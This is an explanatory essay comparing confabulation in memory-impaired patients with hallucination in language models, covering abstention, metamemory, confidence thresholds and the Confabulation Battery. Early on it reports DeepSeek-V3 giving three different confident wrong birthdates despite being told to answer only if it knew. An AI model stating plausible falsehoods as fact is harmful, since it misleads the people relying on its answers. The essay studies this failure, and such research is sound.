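# Failure to answer "I don't know" in confabulating patients and in language models

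## What does it take to answer "I don't know"?

Confabulation is the production of false statements or actions by people with a memory disorder who do not intend to deceive. Physicians have described it since the nineteenth century, mostly in patients with damage to the frontal lobes or to deeper structures connected with them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, which computer scientists call hallucinations. Confabulating patients and language models both often give a false answer when "I don't know" would have been correct. This similarity does not explain why they do so. The patient or model may not have detected that the answer was doubtful, or may have detected it and answered anyway.

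*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows heavy drinking and malnutrition. When her doctor asked how her illness began, CA said it started with a bad sore throat. She couldn't swallow anything, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother called the doctor. Her story would sound ordinary to someone who didn't know her age.

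In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn.

### Confabulation and its forms

Dalla Barba and La Corte define confabulations as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with the patient's history, background, and present and future situation. The lack of intent distinguishes them from lies, so the medical reference work StatPearls calls confabulation "honest lying". It gives the example of a patient who is asked to name the forty-fourth president of the United States and gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know".

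Researchers have not agreed on how many kinds there are. An older scheme separates provoked confabulations, which answer a question, from spontaneous ones, which nobody asked for. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, worked with four forms and looked for each of them in 29 patients with amnesia:

- Intrusions are words that a patient "recalls" from a memorised list although they were never on it. Healthy people produce about one.
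- Momentary confabulations are false answers to questions, or false remarks in conversation. CA's sore throat is one. Most of the published research concerns this form.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are false beliefs that patients act on. Ten of the 29 had them. Five of these kept trying to leave the ward to go to work, and another prepared for dinner guests who did not exist. Such patients are also disoriented: they get the date, the place or the reason for their stay wrong.
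- Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical stories. A 34-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen during a cardiac arrest described a helicopter landing in his garden with soldiers sent to kill him, because he was a spy.

People tend to remember the last kind, but it is rare. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, bizarre or fantastic material made up less than 5% of all confabulations. In most confabulations, the patient mistakes habits and repeated events for a particular occasion. One man waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist, who suspected nothing, that he had only brought a friend to the hospital and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he was unwell too.

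Nahum and colleagues found that the number of intrusions in word-list recall was unrelated to any other form of confabulation. Momentary confabulations were associated with several different weaknesses, including poor mental flexibility. A result about word lists is therefore weak evidence about the patient who is trying to get to the office.

Schnider (2013) reports in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* that doctors now most often see patients act on their confabulations after a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery (a small vessel beneath the frontal lobes), a head injury, or encephalitis. One of his examples is a young lawyer with encephalitis who searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her. Korsakoff's syndrome is the classic cause. Dementia is another cause, though *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes confabulation as rarer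 in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia.

Researchers disagree about where the damage must be. Schnider holds that, apart from patients with dementia or confusional states, every known patient with a localized lesion who acted on such beliefs had damage in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or in areas directly connected with it. This region is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 lesion sites. They include all forms of confabulation, which explains part of the disagreement but not all of it, because they also cite spontaneous confabulators whose orbitofrontal cortex was intact.

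### Hallucination and abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The term does not refer here to seeing or hearing things. It also covers errors on questions where the model has the information it needs. In another example from the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 every time. The word was in the question, so "I don't know" would have been a strange reply. The hallucinations comparable to confabulation are those like the birthday example, where the model does not have the answer.

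Abstention means declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists three grounds on which a model might decline: nobody could answer the question, the model is not confident enough, or the answer would do harm. Only a lack of knowledge matters for a comparison with memory patients. In the survey's notation, a model receives a question *x* and produces a candidate answer *y*, and a function *c*(*x*, *y*) gives its confidence in *y*, from 0 to 1. A refusal function *r*(*x*, *y*) equals 1 when the system abstains fully and 0 when it simply answers. Values in between stand for partial abstention, as when a model says that it can't answer but offers a guess. Some systems use a threshold to make abstention a yes-or-no decision.

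Counting abstentions is complicated because a model can abstain without saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, also accepts expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question itself. A model may also decline for bad reasons, which can make "I don't know" as misleading as a guess. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that merely adding an extra option could lead models to say they couldn't answer, even though their intermediate reasoning contained the right answer.

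### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study metamemory, the supervision of one's own memory, divide it into monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe a lower level that does the remembering and a higher level that keeps a model of how the remembering is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the lower level to the higher, which they compare to listening to a telephone handset. Through control, which they compare to speaking into the handset, the higher level starts, continues or stops a search. Control by itself yields no information about what memory contains, so Nelson and Narens treat monitoring and control as logically independent, and a person could monitor memory well but control it poorly.

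On this account, a person can arrive at "I don't know" in two ways. Sometimes nothing comes to mind, and the person gives up once further search no longer seems worthwhile. How long they search depends partly on the feeling of knowing, a sense that they would recognise the answer if they saw it. At other times a possible answer comes to mind, but the person withholds it because it doesn't seem right. They may judge this slowly and deliberately, or by a feeling of rightness, the quick, intuitive sense that a memory that has just surfaced is correct.

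Some of the evidence that Nelson and Narens collect suggests that people's willingness to answer can change while their memory stays the same. People who have taken marijuana give more wrong answers in recall tests but just as many right ones. Climbers at high altitude on Mount Everest gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in the number of right ones. Nelson and Narens interpret the marijuana result as a change in the threshold for answering. That is plausible, but the drug could also have made people worse at noticing their mistakes, and we can't tell which happened from error counts alone.

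In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) turned the idea into a measurable account. A person retrieves a best candidate answer from memory, assesses the probability that it is correct (monitoring), and compares that probability with a threshold (control). The person sets the threshold according to the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, then answers if the probability reaches it and abstains otherwise. When nothing plausible comes to mind, the best candidate is a wild guess with an assessed probability of zero.

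Three things besides poor memory can then cause errors. The probabilities may not separate right candidates from wrong ones, the threshold may be too high or too low, or the decision to speak may not depend on the probabilities at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applies much the same scheme to language models, dividing abstention into a stage that forms confidence and a stage that uses a threshold to act on it.

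### One hundred questions

Two invented respondents, each of which could be a person or a program, answer the same 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers, comes up with a wrong candidate answer for the other 40, and never abstains. The *flat* respondent has a confidence of 0.8 in every candidate. The *heedless* respondent has a confidence of 0.9 in the 60 it knows and 0.3 in the 40 it doesn't, but its threshold for answering is 0.05, so it answers every question.

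Two respondents can each give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones without ever writing "I don't know", but for different reasons. The flat respondent has no signal of whether it knows an answer, while the heedless respondent has a perfect signal that does not affect its answers. An examiner who sees only the answer sheets cannot tell them apart.

One way to separate them is to require an answer to every question and ask for a confidence rating with each. The ratings show discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (Koriat and Goldsmith call it resolution). There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways of pairing a right answer with a wrong one. AUROC, a measure common in machine learning, is the share of these pairs in which the right answer carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The heedless respondent scores 1. The flat respondent ties on every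 pair and scores 0.5, which is what coin-flipping would give. Psychologists more often use gamma. With *C* for the number of pairs that confidence puts in the correct order and *D* for the number it puts in the wrong order,

gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Gamma is 1 for the heedless respondent. It is undefined for the flat one, because every pair is a tie and gamma excludes ties.

Calibration, unlike discrimination, is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The flat respondent says 0.8 and is right 60% of the time, so it is off by 0.2. The heedless respondent is off by 0.1 on the questions it knows (0.9 against 100% right) and by 0.3 on the rest (0.3 against none right), for an average of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. The two are nearly equal in calibration, although the heedless respondent discriminates perfectly and the flat one not at all. If the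 flat respondent lowered its constant rating to 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would still not show which 40 answers were wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith give the reverse case, in which someone who rates every right answer 0.41 and every wrong one 0.40 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

The other test is to move the threshold.

| Threshold | Flat respondent | Heedless respondent |
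|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| 0.50 | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 right, none wrong, 40 abstentions |
| 0.85 | 100 abstentions | 60 right, none wrong, 40 abstentions |
| 0.95 | 100 abstentions | 100 abstentions |

No threshold lets the flat respondent drop its errors and keep its correct answers, because it answers either everything or nothing. The heedless respondent drops all its errors once the threshold passes 0.3, without losing any correct answers.

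An experimenter can't directly set a person's threshold for answering, but can change the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns *g* points, a wrong one loses *k*, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering with a probability *p* of being right gains points on average when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*k*, or *p* > *k*/(*g* + *k*). With equal stakes, the best threshold is 0.5. With a penalty ten times the reward, it is 10/11, or about 0.91, and calibration starts to matter. The heedless respondent has only 0.9 confidence in answers that are in fact always right, so if it applied this threshold, it would abstain on all 100 questions and forgo 60 points.

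Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions. A right answer then earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other. Among students who had to produce their own answers, 47% of answers were right on the first test. When they could skip, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the mild penalty and 88% under the severe one, but they answered fewer questions correctly, about 38% of the total. Confidence predicted correctness well (gamma 0.87) and predicted the decision to answer even better (0.97). Across all groups, the estimated confidence threshold for answering rose, as it should, from 0.61 under the mild penalty to 0.84 under the severe one.

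In a further experiment, 30 students were given questions chosen to mislead, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. Gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.90 on ordinary questions but only 0.26 on these. The students still relied on their confidence almost as much, with similar thresholds for answering. Of the questions they chose to answer, they got only 21% of the misleading ones right, compared with 75% of the ordinary ones. Healthy people with working control therefore give confident false answers when their monitoring is inaccurate.

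The students had to answer every question at some point, which matters because a test that only offers a chance to opt out can't measure how accurate self-knowledge is, as Fleming and Dolan (2012) point out in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*. Such a test provides no answer to mark when the respondent opts out, and no separate judgment to compare with the mark when the respondent answers.

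Ratings are also flawed, because a poor rating may hide a signal that exists. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their minds as data to be explained, produced by an imperfect instrument. For instance, someone torn between two good candidate answers may report low confidence in the one they pick, though each seemed strong when it came to mind. This problem applies at least as much to the number a language model types when asked how sure it is.

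Confabulating patients and language models may lack a signal of whether they know the answer, or they may have one and fail to act on it. If they have one, raising the penalty for errors can show why they don't use it. A respondent whose confidence threshold for answering is merely too low will start to abstain on the questions it is likely to get wrong. If its confidence doesn't affect its decision to answer, it will respond as before, or abstain more often without choosing the questions any better. If the signal is missing, a demand for caution can reduce errors only by suppressing right answers along with wrong ones.

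## Do confabulating patients really fail to say "I don't know"?

Accounts of confabulation usually start with a patient who is asked about a part of his past he can't remember and gives a plausible answer instead of admitting that he doesn't know. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation in patients and in everyday life, gives the example of Henry, who has frontal damage. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When asked how he had four children in four months, he says, also falsely, that he adopted them. Henry believes what he says, and the article describes him as filling the gaps in his knowledge with plausible hypotheses.

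The gap-filling hypothesis explains confabulation as a way to cover gaps in memory. Nahum and colleagues review several versions of this old idea. Karl Bonhoeffer, a German psychiatrist, proposed in 1901 that patients want to avoid embarrassment. Twenty years later Arnold Pick suspected an unconscious process, like the one that hides the blind spot in each eye. Others have thought that patients make an unhappy situation sound better. Many confabulations have a cheerful tone, although physicians have also recorded grim ones. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described confabulation as inventing events to fill gaps in memory.

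If patients invent answers to fill any gap in what they know, the topic of the question shouldn't matter. They should also invent answers to questions that nobody can answer.

### Who is Princess Lolita?

Mercer and colleagues came close to testing this in 1977. They asked patients very difficult questions, of the kind most healthy people answer with "I don't know". In a second session, they repeated the questions that a patient had answered that way, but claimed that the patient had given an answer the first time and that the examiner had forgotten to write it down. This strongly encouraged anyone inclined to cover up a gap to do so, yet the number of answers patients produced was unrelated to how much they confabulated. The method also depends on patients saying "I don't know" in the first session.

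Mercer and colleagues had to assume that their patients didn't know the answers. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, did not need that assumption because they asked about things that do not exist. Their questionnaire had 15 real items, such as "Who is Prince Charles?" and "What is a gazelle?", and 15 fake ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?". The examiner did not press for answers and only told people to answer as well as they could.

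Twelve healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, and none answered more than three. Ten amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations averaged 1.1, and five who did averaged 3.2. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but one group had only five patients, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Those five also behaved very differently from one another, which the average doesn't show. Two answered no fake questions, and the published mean, median and range imply that the other three answered one, seven and eight. One of the two who answered none was a 45-year-old man with a head injury from a motorcycle accident, who confabulated vividly and acted on it. He once went to a doctor's office to ask for the telephone so that he could arrange that afternoon's deer hunt with his friends, and on another occasion he was deeply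 worried that the army might refuse him leave the next day. But he did not claim to know who Princess Lolita was. Among the other amnesic patients, a 42-year-old woman answered six fake questions, though she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation.

Nahum and colleagues later gave a similar questionnaire to 25 of their 29 amnesic patients. In total, the patients were asked 375 questions about non-existent people, places and words, and they invented answers to 15 (4%). Five patients gave all 15 of these answers. The mean of 0.6 invented answers per patient is slightly lower than the healthy average in the 1996 study, although the questions were not identical. Seven of the 25 patients acted on their confabulations, and four of those seven invented no answers on the questionnaire.

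The same study offers some evidence for a general tendency to fill gaps, but it is weaker than the reported correlation suggests. Patients who invented more answers to the fake questions also confabulated more on a separate questionnaire about their lives and general knowledge (*R* = 0.69). Nahum and colleagues conclude that some of the false answers patients give in conversation reflect a tendency to fill gaps, whether conscious or not. But only 15 patients had scores on both questionnaires, and much of the correlation came from the man who described soldiers landing in his garden, who had the highest score on each. Without him, the published individual scores give a correlation of about 0.30, which could easily arise by chance among 14 people.

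Fake names are also limited because they test general knowledge, where confabulating patients make few mistakes anyway. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, all 19 patients who took the separate questionnaire confabulated at least once. They averaged 6.1 confabulations on questions about their own lives and whereabouts but only 0.8 on general knowledge. A patient who says "I don't know" when asked about Princess Lolita might still be unable to say it when asked about last Tuesday. A better test would use questions about the patient's own past that nobody could answer.

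### The Confabulation Battery

Gianfranco Dalla Barba, a neuropsychologist whose work with La Corte appeared in the previous section, developed such a test, the Confabulation Battery. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2017) describes its current form, which has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 domains. Nine domains contain ordinary questions about facts of the patient's life (age, address, number of children), episodes from the patient's past, orientation in time and place, the meanings of words, public facts from three periods, the patient's future ("What are you going to do tomorrow?") and the world's future.

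The last two domains consist of questions to which healthy people reply "I don't know". One covers general knowledge, for example "What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?", and the other covers the person's own past, for example "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?". Unlike Princess Lolita, Marilyn Monroe's father and the patient's activities on that day were real.

The examiners classify every reply as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or a confabulation. For the two special domains, "I don't know" counts as correct. A small distortion counts as wrong and a major discrepancy as a confabulation, but Dalla Barba and colleagues admit that this distinction is arbitrary. They set numerical cutoffs only for questions about time, where an answer counts as a confabulation if it is more than five years off the current year or more than four hours off the time of day. Four raters independently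 judged the other answers and agreed on all of them.

Dalla Barba and colleagues gave the battery to 13 amnesic patients and 13 healthy people of similar age and education. All the patients were severe confabulators, meaning they confabulated on at least 40% of the questions about personal episodes. But they confabulated on only about a fifth of the whole battery, with 471 confabulations in 2,145 answers at the first testing and 396 at a second testing about a year later.

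The severe confabulators gave fewer correct answers about personal episodes than in any other domain. They did best on facts about themselves, such as their age and date of birth, but not significantly better than in the two "I don't know" domains, which included a question about Marilyn Monroe's father. The healthy group gave more correct answers in every domain and hardly confabulated.

Part of the patients' success comes from the scoring, because someone with no memory who answered "I don't know" to everything would get 30 answers right, all in these two domains. The number of confabulations is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the patients look less competent. They confabulated most about personal episodes and least about orientation, word meanings and the world's future. The "I don't know" domains fell in between, with significantly more confabulations than the lowest three.

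Nahum and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the battery, reported that confabulations to its "I don't know" questions were "extremely rare", so they did not analyse them separately. The two findings are compatible because the studies selected different patients. Nahum and colleagues chose patients with amnesia, many of whom confabulated only a few times on the questionnaire. Dalla Barba and colleagues studied only severe confabulators, among whom invented answers to unanswerable questions are more common.

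The repeat testing also showed that confabulation depends on the question as well as the patient. When a question had led to a confabulation the first time, it led to another a year later in 45% of cases, and 73% of these repeats were of the same type. CA, the woman with the sore throat, was more consistent in an earlier study, where she confabulated again on 91% of the same questions.

### Patients who do answer

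A few patients have an answer for everything. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba and Decaix, 2009) describes LM, a 68-year-old man who had developed Korsakoff's syndrome after more than 30 years of heavy drinking. When asked the title question, he said he had spent the day in the Senart Forest, where he had often gone with his family. He also said he remembered wearing shorts and a T-shirt on the first day of summer in 1979.

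Dalla Barba and Decaix call this condition confabulatory hypermnesia, an excess of false memory. They published the case because it was unusual; in their experience, confabulating patients and healthy people alike most often answer such questions with "I don't know". LM was the first reported case, according to an announcement of the study that Medical Xpress carried in 2009 under the same title. His brain scan was unremarkable, and the researchers could not trace his behaviour to a more basic cognitive deficit. They propose that his awareness of his personal past had expanded beyond the limits of time and detail that other confabulators stay within. This adequately describes how LM differs from other patients, but it hardly explains why.

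LM is an extreme case, but milder forms exist. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who had been drinking a bottle of whisky a day. C thought that he was 42 and that the year was 1976. When an examiner asked about Marilyn Monroe's father, C said he had been a chauffeur. C also said that he had worked the previous year as an aircraft technician, a job he had held 30 years earlier.

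Kopelman compares C's confabulation scores on the battery with those of four other people or groups. They include AB, an earlier patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who had confabulated just as severely, and D and E, who had brain damage but did not confabulate clinically.

| Questions | C | AB | D (temporal lobe damage) | E (frontal damage) | Two healthy people (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal episodes | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
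| "I don't know", own past | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| "I don't know", general knowledge | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

C and AB answered more of the unanswerable questions about their own past than the healthy people did, so confabulating patients do not always say "I don't know" as readily as healthy people. But E scored as high as C on these questions without confabulating about ordinary episodes. The sample is too small to say much, but damage to the frontal lobes may make someone readier to answer unanswerable questions whether or not it also makes them confabulate. On general knowledge, neither C nor AB did worse than the healthy pair. C said that Marilyn Monroe's father was a chauffeur, but healthy people sometimes guess about him too.

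By contrast, M.L., a 55-year-old woman who began to confabulate after an aneurysm at the front of her brain, confabulated just as much at every level of difficulty, even when the questions were deliberately impossible. Jarrett (2008), in *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?*, summarises the study, in which Gian Zannino and colleagues compared her with two patients whose frontal damage had not led to confabulation and with five healthy people. M.L. said that on her last journey by ship she had boarded in Lyons, which is far from the sea, and sailed to Great Britain. When the researchers asked what job the poet Baudelaire's sister did, she said "tailor", while the healthy people said they didn't know.

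Zannino and colleagues argue that M.L. was often not trying to remember. They reason that if she had trouble retrieving memories, harder questions should have made it worse. They also gave her tasks that required no recollection. She added features to a simple line drawing when copying it, and gave the origins of words when asked to define them. In their view, she could not choose the mental process that a task required, and she felt compelled to reply.

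Their first argument is weaker than their second, because a patient who searched her memory but never checked what came up would also answer easy and impossible questions with equal readiness, like the respondent in the previous section whose confidence was the same for every answer. The drawing is harder to explain this way, since M.L. had the original to copy and did not have to remember anything. If Zannino and colleagues are right about her, she never began the search that might have revealed her ignorance, so the question of whether she noticed it hardly arises.

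Of the measures Nahum and colleagues included in their analysis, only slowness in switching between two simple sequences predicted how many fake questions a patient answered. This fits the account loosely, but it does not show that most confabulators resemble M.L. Most of the patients in these studies did not fail on impossible questions the way she did.

### Why yesterday is harder than 13 March 1985

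A patient with severe amnesia may remember no more of yesterday than of a Wednesday in 1985. Yet the typical patient says "I don't know" when asked about 1985 and describes a day at the office when asked about yesterday. Dalla Barba and La Corte offer a partial explanation: confabulators mistake habits for particular events, so a question about yesterday brings up what the patient used to do every day.

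Serra and colleagues (2014) showed patients some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not. The patients who made this mistake more often also reported more habits as particular events on the Confabulation Battery.

This explains where the false answer comes from, but not why most patients don't give one about 1985. An old routine could supply an answer for that date too, and LM's trip to the forest shows how easily a patient can use one. The others may say "I don't know" because a date alone brings nothing to mind. Or they may recognise, as healthy people do at once, that nobody remembers what they did on an arbitrary day decades ago. That would require only some general knowledge of what people can remember, not access to the memory itself.

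Yesterday is different on both counts, because people expect to remember it and a plausible memory comes to mind. A patient who thinks he remembers going to work isn't aware of a gap to fill. This is the main difficulty for the older form of the gap-filling hypothesis, in which the patient notices a gap and hides it to avoid embarrassment.

Schnider and colleagues showed their 16 patients long series of pictures, shapes and made-up words, some of which recurred after about 20 other items, and asked which ones they had already seen. Several patients scored in the normal range, including some who acted on their confabulations. These patients were amnesic, since they could recall almost nothing from a word list after a delay. But they had stored new information, so a confabulation does not necessarily fill a gap in memory.

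Schnider and colleagues concluded in 1996 that an indiscriminate urge to fill gaps is not a common cause of confabulation. The group later softened this conclusion. In his 2013 review, Schnider accepts that gap-filling may account for some of the false answers patients give in conversation, but finds no connection with the false beliefs that patients act on. He also suggests it might influence what those beliefs are about and how readily patients talk about them. His reading seems fair, though the correlation behind the concession is fragile. Gap-filling remains a possible explanation for patients who will answer almost anything, such as the two who answered seven and eight fake questions in 1996, but it does not explain the man with the deer hunt.

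Patients who answer almost anything are a minority with no obvious feature in common. Some act on their confabulations and some don't, and LM and M.L. have different illnesses. Most confabulating patients fail more selectively, on questions about their own lives. Dalla Barba (2020), in *Screening for confabulations with the confabulation screen*, used this pattern to build a short test of ten questions about personal episodes, and gave it to 30 confabulating patients and 97 healthy people. Patients who confabulated more on this test also confabulated more on the full battery about their past, where they were and their plans, but their scores did not predict how much they confabulated about impersonal matters. This is further evidence against a single tendency to fill every gap, from twice as many patients as Nahum and colleagues used for the correlation they reported.

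Most confabulating patients can say "I don't know", and they often do when a name is unfamiliar or a date is too remote to recall. Those cases are easy because the patient has no answer in mind to reject. The man who describes yesterday's work at the office does have an answer in mind, and it consists of things he really did many times. To say "I don't know", he would have to doubt a memory that probably seems genuine to him. Asking him about an unfamiliar name, such as Princess Lolita, cannot show whether he feels that doubt.

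## Is the feeling of knowing impaired in confabulating patients?

People need little self-knowledge to say "I don't know" about Princess Lolita, but they need more to judge whether they would recognize an answer they can't recall. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may feel sure of picking it out of a list, and equally sure that no list would help with the capital of Bhutan. If this feeling of knowing misleads confabulating patients, they may keep trying to answer questions when they should say "I don't know."

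### Recall, judge, recognise

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, devised the standard test, which *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* calls the recall-judge-recognize procedure. It has three steps:

1. The person tries to answer a series of questions, either on general knowledge or on something they learned earlier in the session. The experimenter sets aside the questions they get right.
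2. For each answer they couldn't recall, the person rates how likely they are to recognise it.
3. The person tries to pick each missing answer from a list of alternatives.

Hart tried this on groups of 22 and 16 people, and their ratings predicted fairly well which answers they would recognise. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) also checked people's ratings against how well they relearned the missing answers, but nearly all the work with patients uses recognition tests.

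Gamma works here much as it did for confidence in the example of the hundred questions, except that it now compares answers the person later recognised with answers they did not. Suppose Ann and Ben each fail to recall six answers, A to F, and rate how likely they are to recognise each one, from 1 ("I would be guessing") to 4 ("I would certainly recognise it"). Both then recognise A, B and C but not D, E and F.

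| Answer | Recognised? | Ann's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4 | 4 |
| B | yes | 3 | 2 |
| C | yes | 2 | 2 |
| D | no | 3 | 3 |
| E | no | 2 | 3 |
| F | no | 1 | 1 |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a recognised answer with a missed one. Ann gave the recognised answer the higher rating in six pairs and the lower rating in one (C against D). The other two pairs are ties, which gamma excludes. Her score is therefore (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.71. Ben rated five pairs in the right order and four in the wrong order, so his score is (5 − 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.11, close to the average of 0 for random ratings. Ann and Ben recognise the same number of answers and have the same mean rating, 2.5, but Ann is better at telling which answers she will recognise.

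Gamma is unstable with so few questions. If Ann had rated D as 4 instead of 3, her score would have fallen to 0.43. Lucky guesses on the recognition test also pull it towards 0. The feeling-of-knowing judgment is also difficult to make. In *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, Chua and Solinger (2015) showed people a scene and asked whether they would remember the face that had gone with it. They then chose a face and rated their confidence. Their confidence was more accurate than their feeling of knowing had been, presumably because they had seen the faces by then.

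### Where the feeling comes from

Fleming and Dolan describe two main theories of how people make feeling-of-knowing judgments: a direct-access view, on which people inspect the contents of their memory, and an inferential view, on which they rely on clues that may be only loosely connected to the missing answer. If people had direct access, the feeling should usually match what is in memory.

The feeling of knowing can fairly easily be wrong. Koriat (1993) proposed in *How do we know that we know?* that the feeling is a by-product of trying to remember. Someone searching for a name may come up with its first letter, the person's job or a similar name, and the more of this material comes to mind, the stronger the feeling becomes. In Koriat's experiments, correct and incorrect material strengthened the feeling equally. The feeling is still usually a decent guide, because people tend to come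 up with more about things they have actually stored in memory.

Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found in two experiments that people also reported a stronger feeling of knowing when they made the judgment in a familiar context. The time they spent on unsuccessful searches changed along with the feeling. So the feeling can rise for reasons unrelated to the answer, and this may affect behaviour.

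### Korsakoff's syndrome and frontal damage

In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome had a less accurate feeling of knowing than other amnesic patients who did equally well on the recognition test. Matching the groups on recognition mattered because, as Fleming and Dolan point out, people who do worse on a task usually also judge their performance less accurately. Since both groups recognised about as much, amnesia alone can't explain the difference. Korsakoff's syndrome also shrinks the orbitofrontal cortex, and in 1989 Shimamura, Squire and Jeri Janowsky reported that patients with frontal damage could have an inaccurate feeling of knowing without being amnesic.

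These two results are good evidence that memory and the monitoring of memory can fail separately, but they give little evidence about which part of the frontal lobes is responsible. In 2004 David Schnyer and colleagues compared the locations of patients' frontal lesions and found that poor predictions were associated with damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The patients also had weaker memories, but this did not fully account for their poor predictions. Their confidence in answers they had already given was as accurate as that of healthy people.

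In 2008, Mandana Modirrousta and Lesley Fellows found the same combination, an inaccurate feeling of knowing with intact confidence judgments, in patients whose recognition was as good as the control group's. But these patients' lesions overlapped in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Jasmeet Pannu and colleagues found the opposite problem, inaccurate confidence in their answers, mainly in patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes. Fleming and Dolan conclude that predictions about memory may depend on the inner surface and confidence in past answers on the outer side.

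Brain imaging has not settled which region the feeling of knowing depends on. Fleming and Dolan cite a study in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when people judged their feeling of knowing accurately. *Thinking about thinking* (2018), a meta-analysis, pooled 14 studies of people predicting their own memory and found consistent activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the right insula, but not in the ventromedial region. The posterior medial area is closer to the site that Modirrousta and Fellows identified. Imaging can't show that a judgment depends on an active region, so the meta-analysis doesn't refute Schnyer's result. Still, the evidence is stronger for the inner surface of the frontal lobes in general than for the ventromedial part, which is most often damaged in confabulating patients.

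### Patients chosen for something else

All these researchers chose patients for their diagnosis or lesion site, not for confabulating, and neither Korsakoff's syndrome nor a frontal lesion guarantees confabulation. Kopelman's patient E had frontal damage and never confabulated clinically. *A Clinician’s View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome* (2022) describes confabulation as varying in intensity and frequency from patient to patient. A Korsakoff group could include someone like LM, who had an answer for every date, alongside people who hardly confabulate. A low average gamma in such a group doesn't show whether the confabulators produced it.

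In *Confabulation* (1995), Moscovitch wrote that no one had reported how confabulating patients did on feeling-of-knowing tests. He thought it very likely that they would do even worse than other patients with frontal damage. In 2006, Asaf Gilboa and colleagues, who had run memory experiments with confabulating patients, wrote that little was known about these patients' feeling of knowing. Direct measurements are still very scarce.

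Moscovitch based his prediction on Koriat's experiments, in which healthy people had a strong feeling of knowing when relevant but incorrect material came to mind. He suggested that the same thing happens in confabulation. A healthy person holds the material back and is left with the feeling that the answer is close, whereas a confabulating patient, whose monitoring is damaged, says it aloud. The idea is attractive because it would make the patients' false memories an exaggerated form of something everyone experiences, but it is an analogy between two groups that nobody had compared on the same test.

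The closest substitute for direct evidence comes from Alzheimer's disease. *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease* (Brandt, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reviews a 2016 study of 49 patients, 27 of whom were unaware of their memory problems. The unaware patients gave higher feeling-of-knowing ratings than the aware patients to items they then got wrong, but not to items they got right. Confabulating patients are often unaware of their condition too, so they might show a similar pattern.

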